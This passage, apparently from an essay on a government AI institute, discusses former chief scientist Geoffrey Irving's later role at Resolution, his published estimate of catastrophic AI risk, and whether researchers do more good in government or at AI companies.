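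Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, could speak more freely after he left government. By October 2026 he had co-founded a new organisation, Resolution, and was one of the four independent witnesses. That month, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. An official could hardly have published that figure without people taking it for government policy. On the other hand, the prime minister read the institute's much more cautious words aloud to MPs, and Irving's years in government are probably part of why MPs wanted to hear from him.

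Most of the institute's other researchers would probably have worked for AI companies, universities or non-profits. An extra person probably made more difference in government, which started with almost no AI researchers, than at a leading company, which can usually find another good engineer. This is less clear for safety specialists, who were scarce everywhere. A specialist who joined the institute might instead have built better safeguards at a company, with full access to its models, but might have had little say over whether the company released those models.
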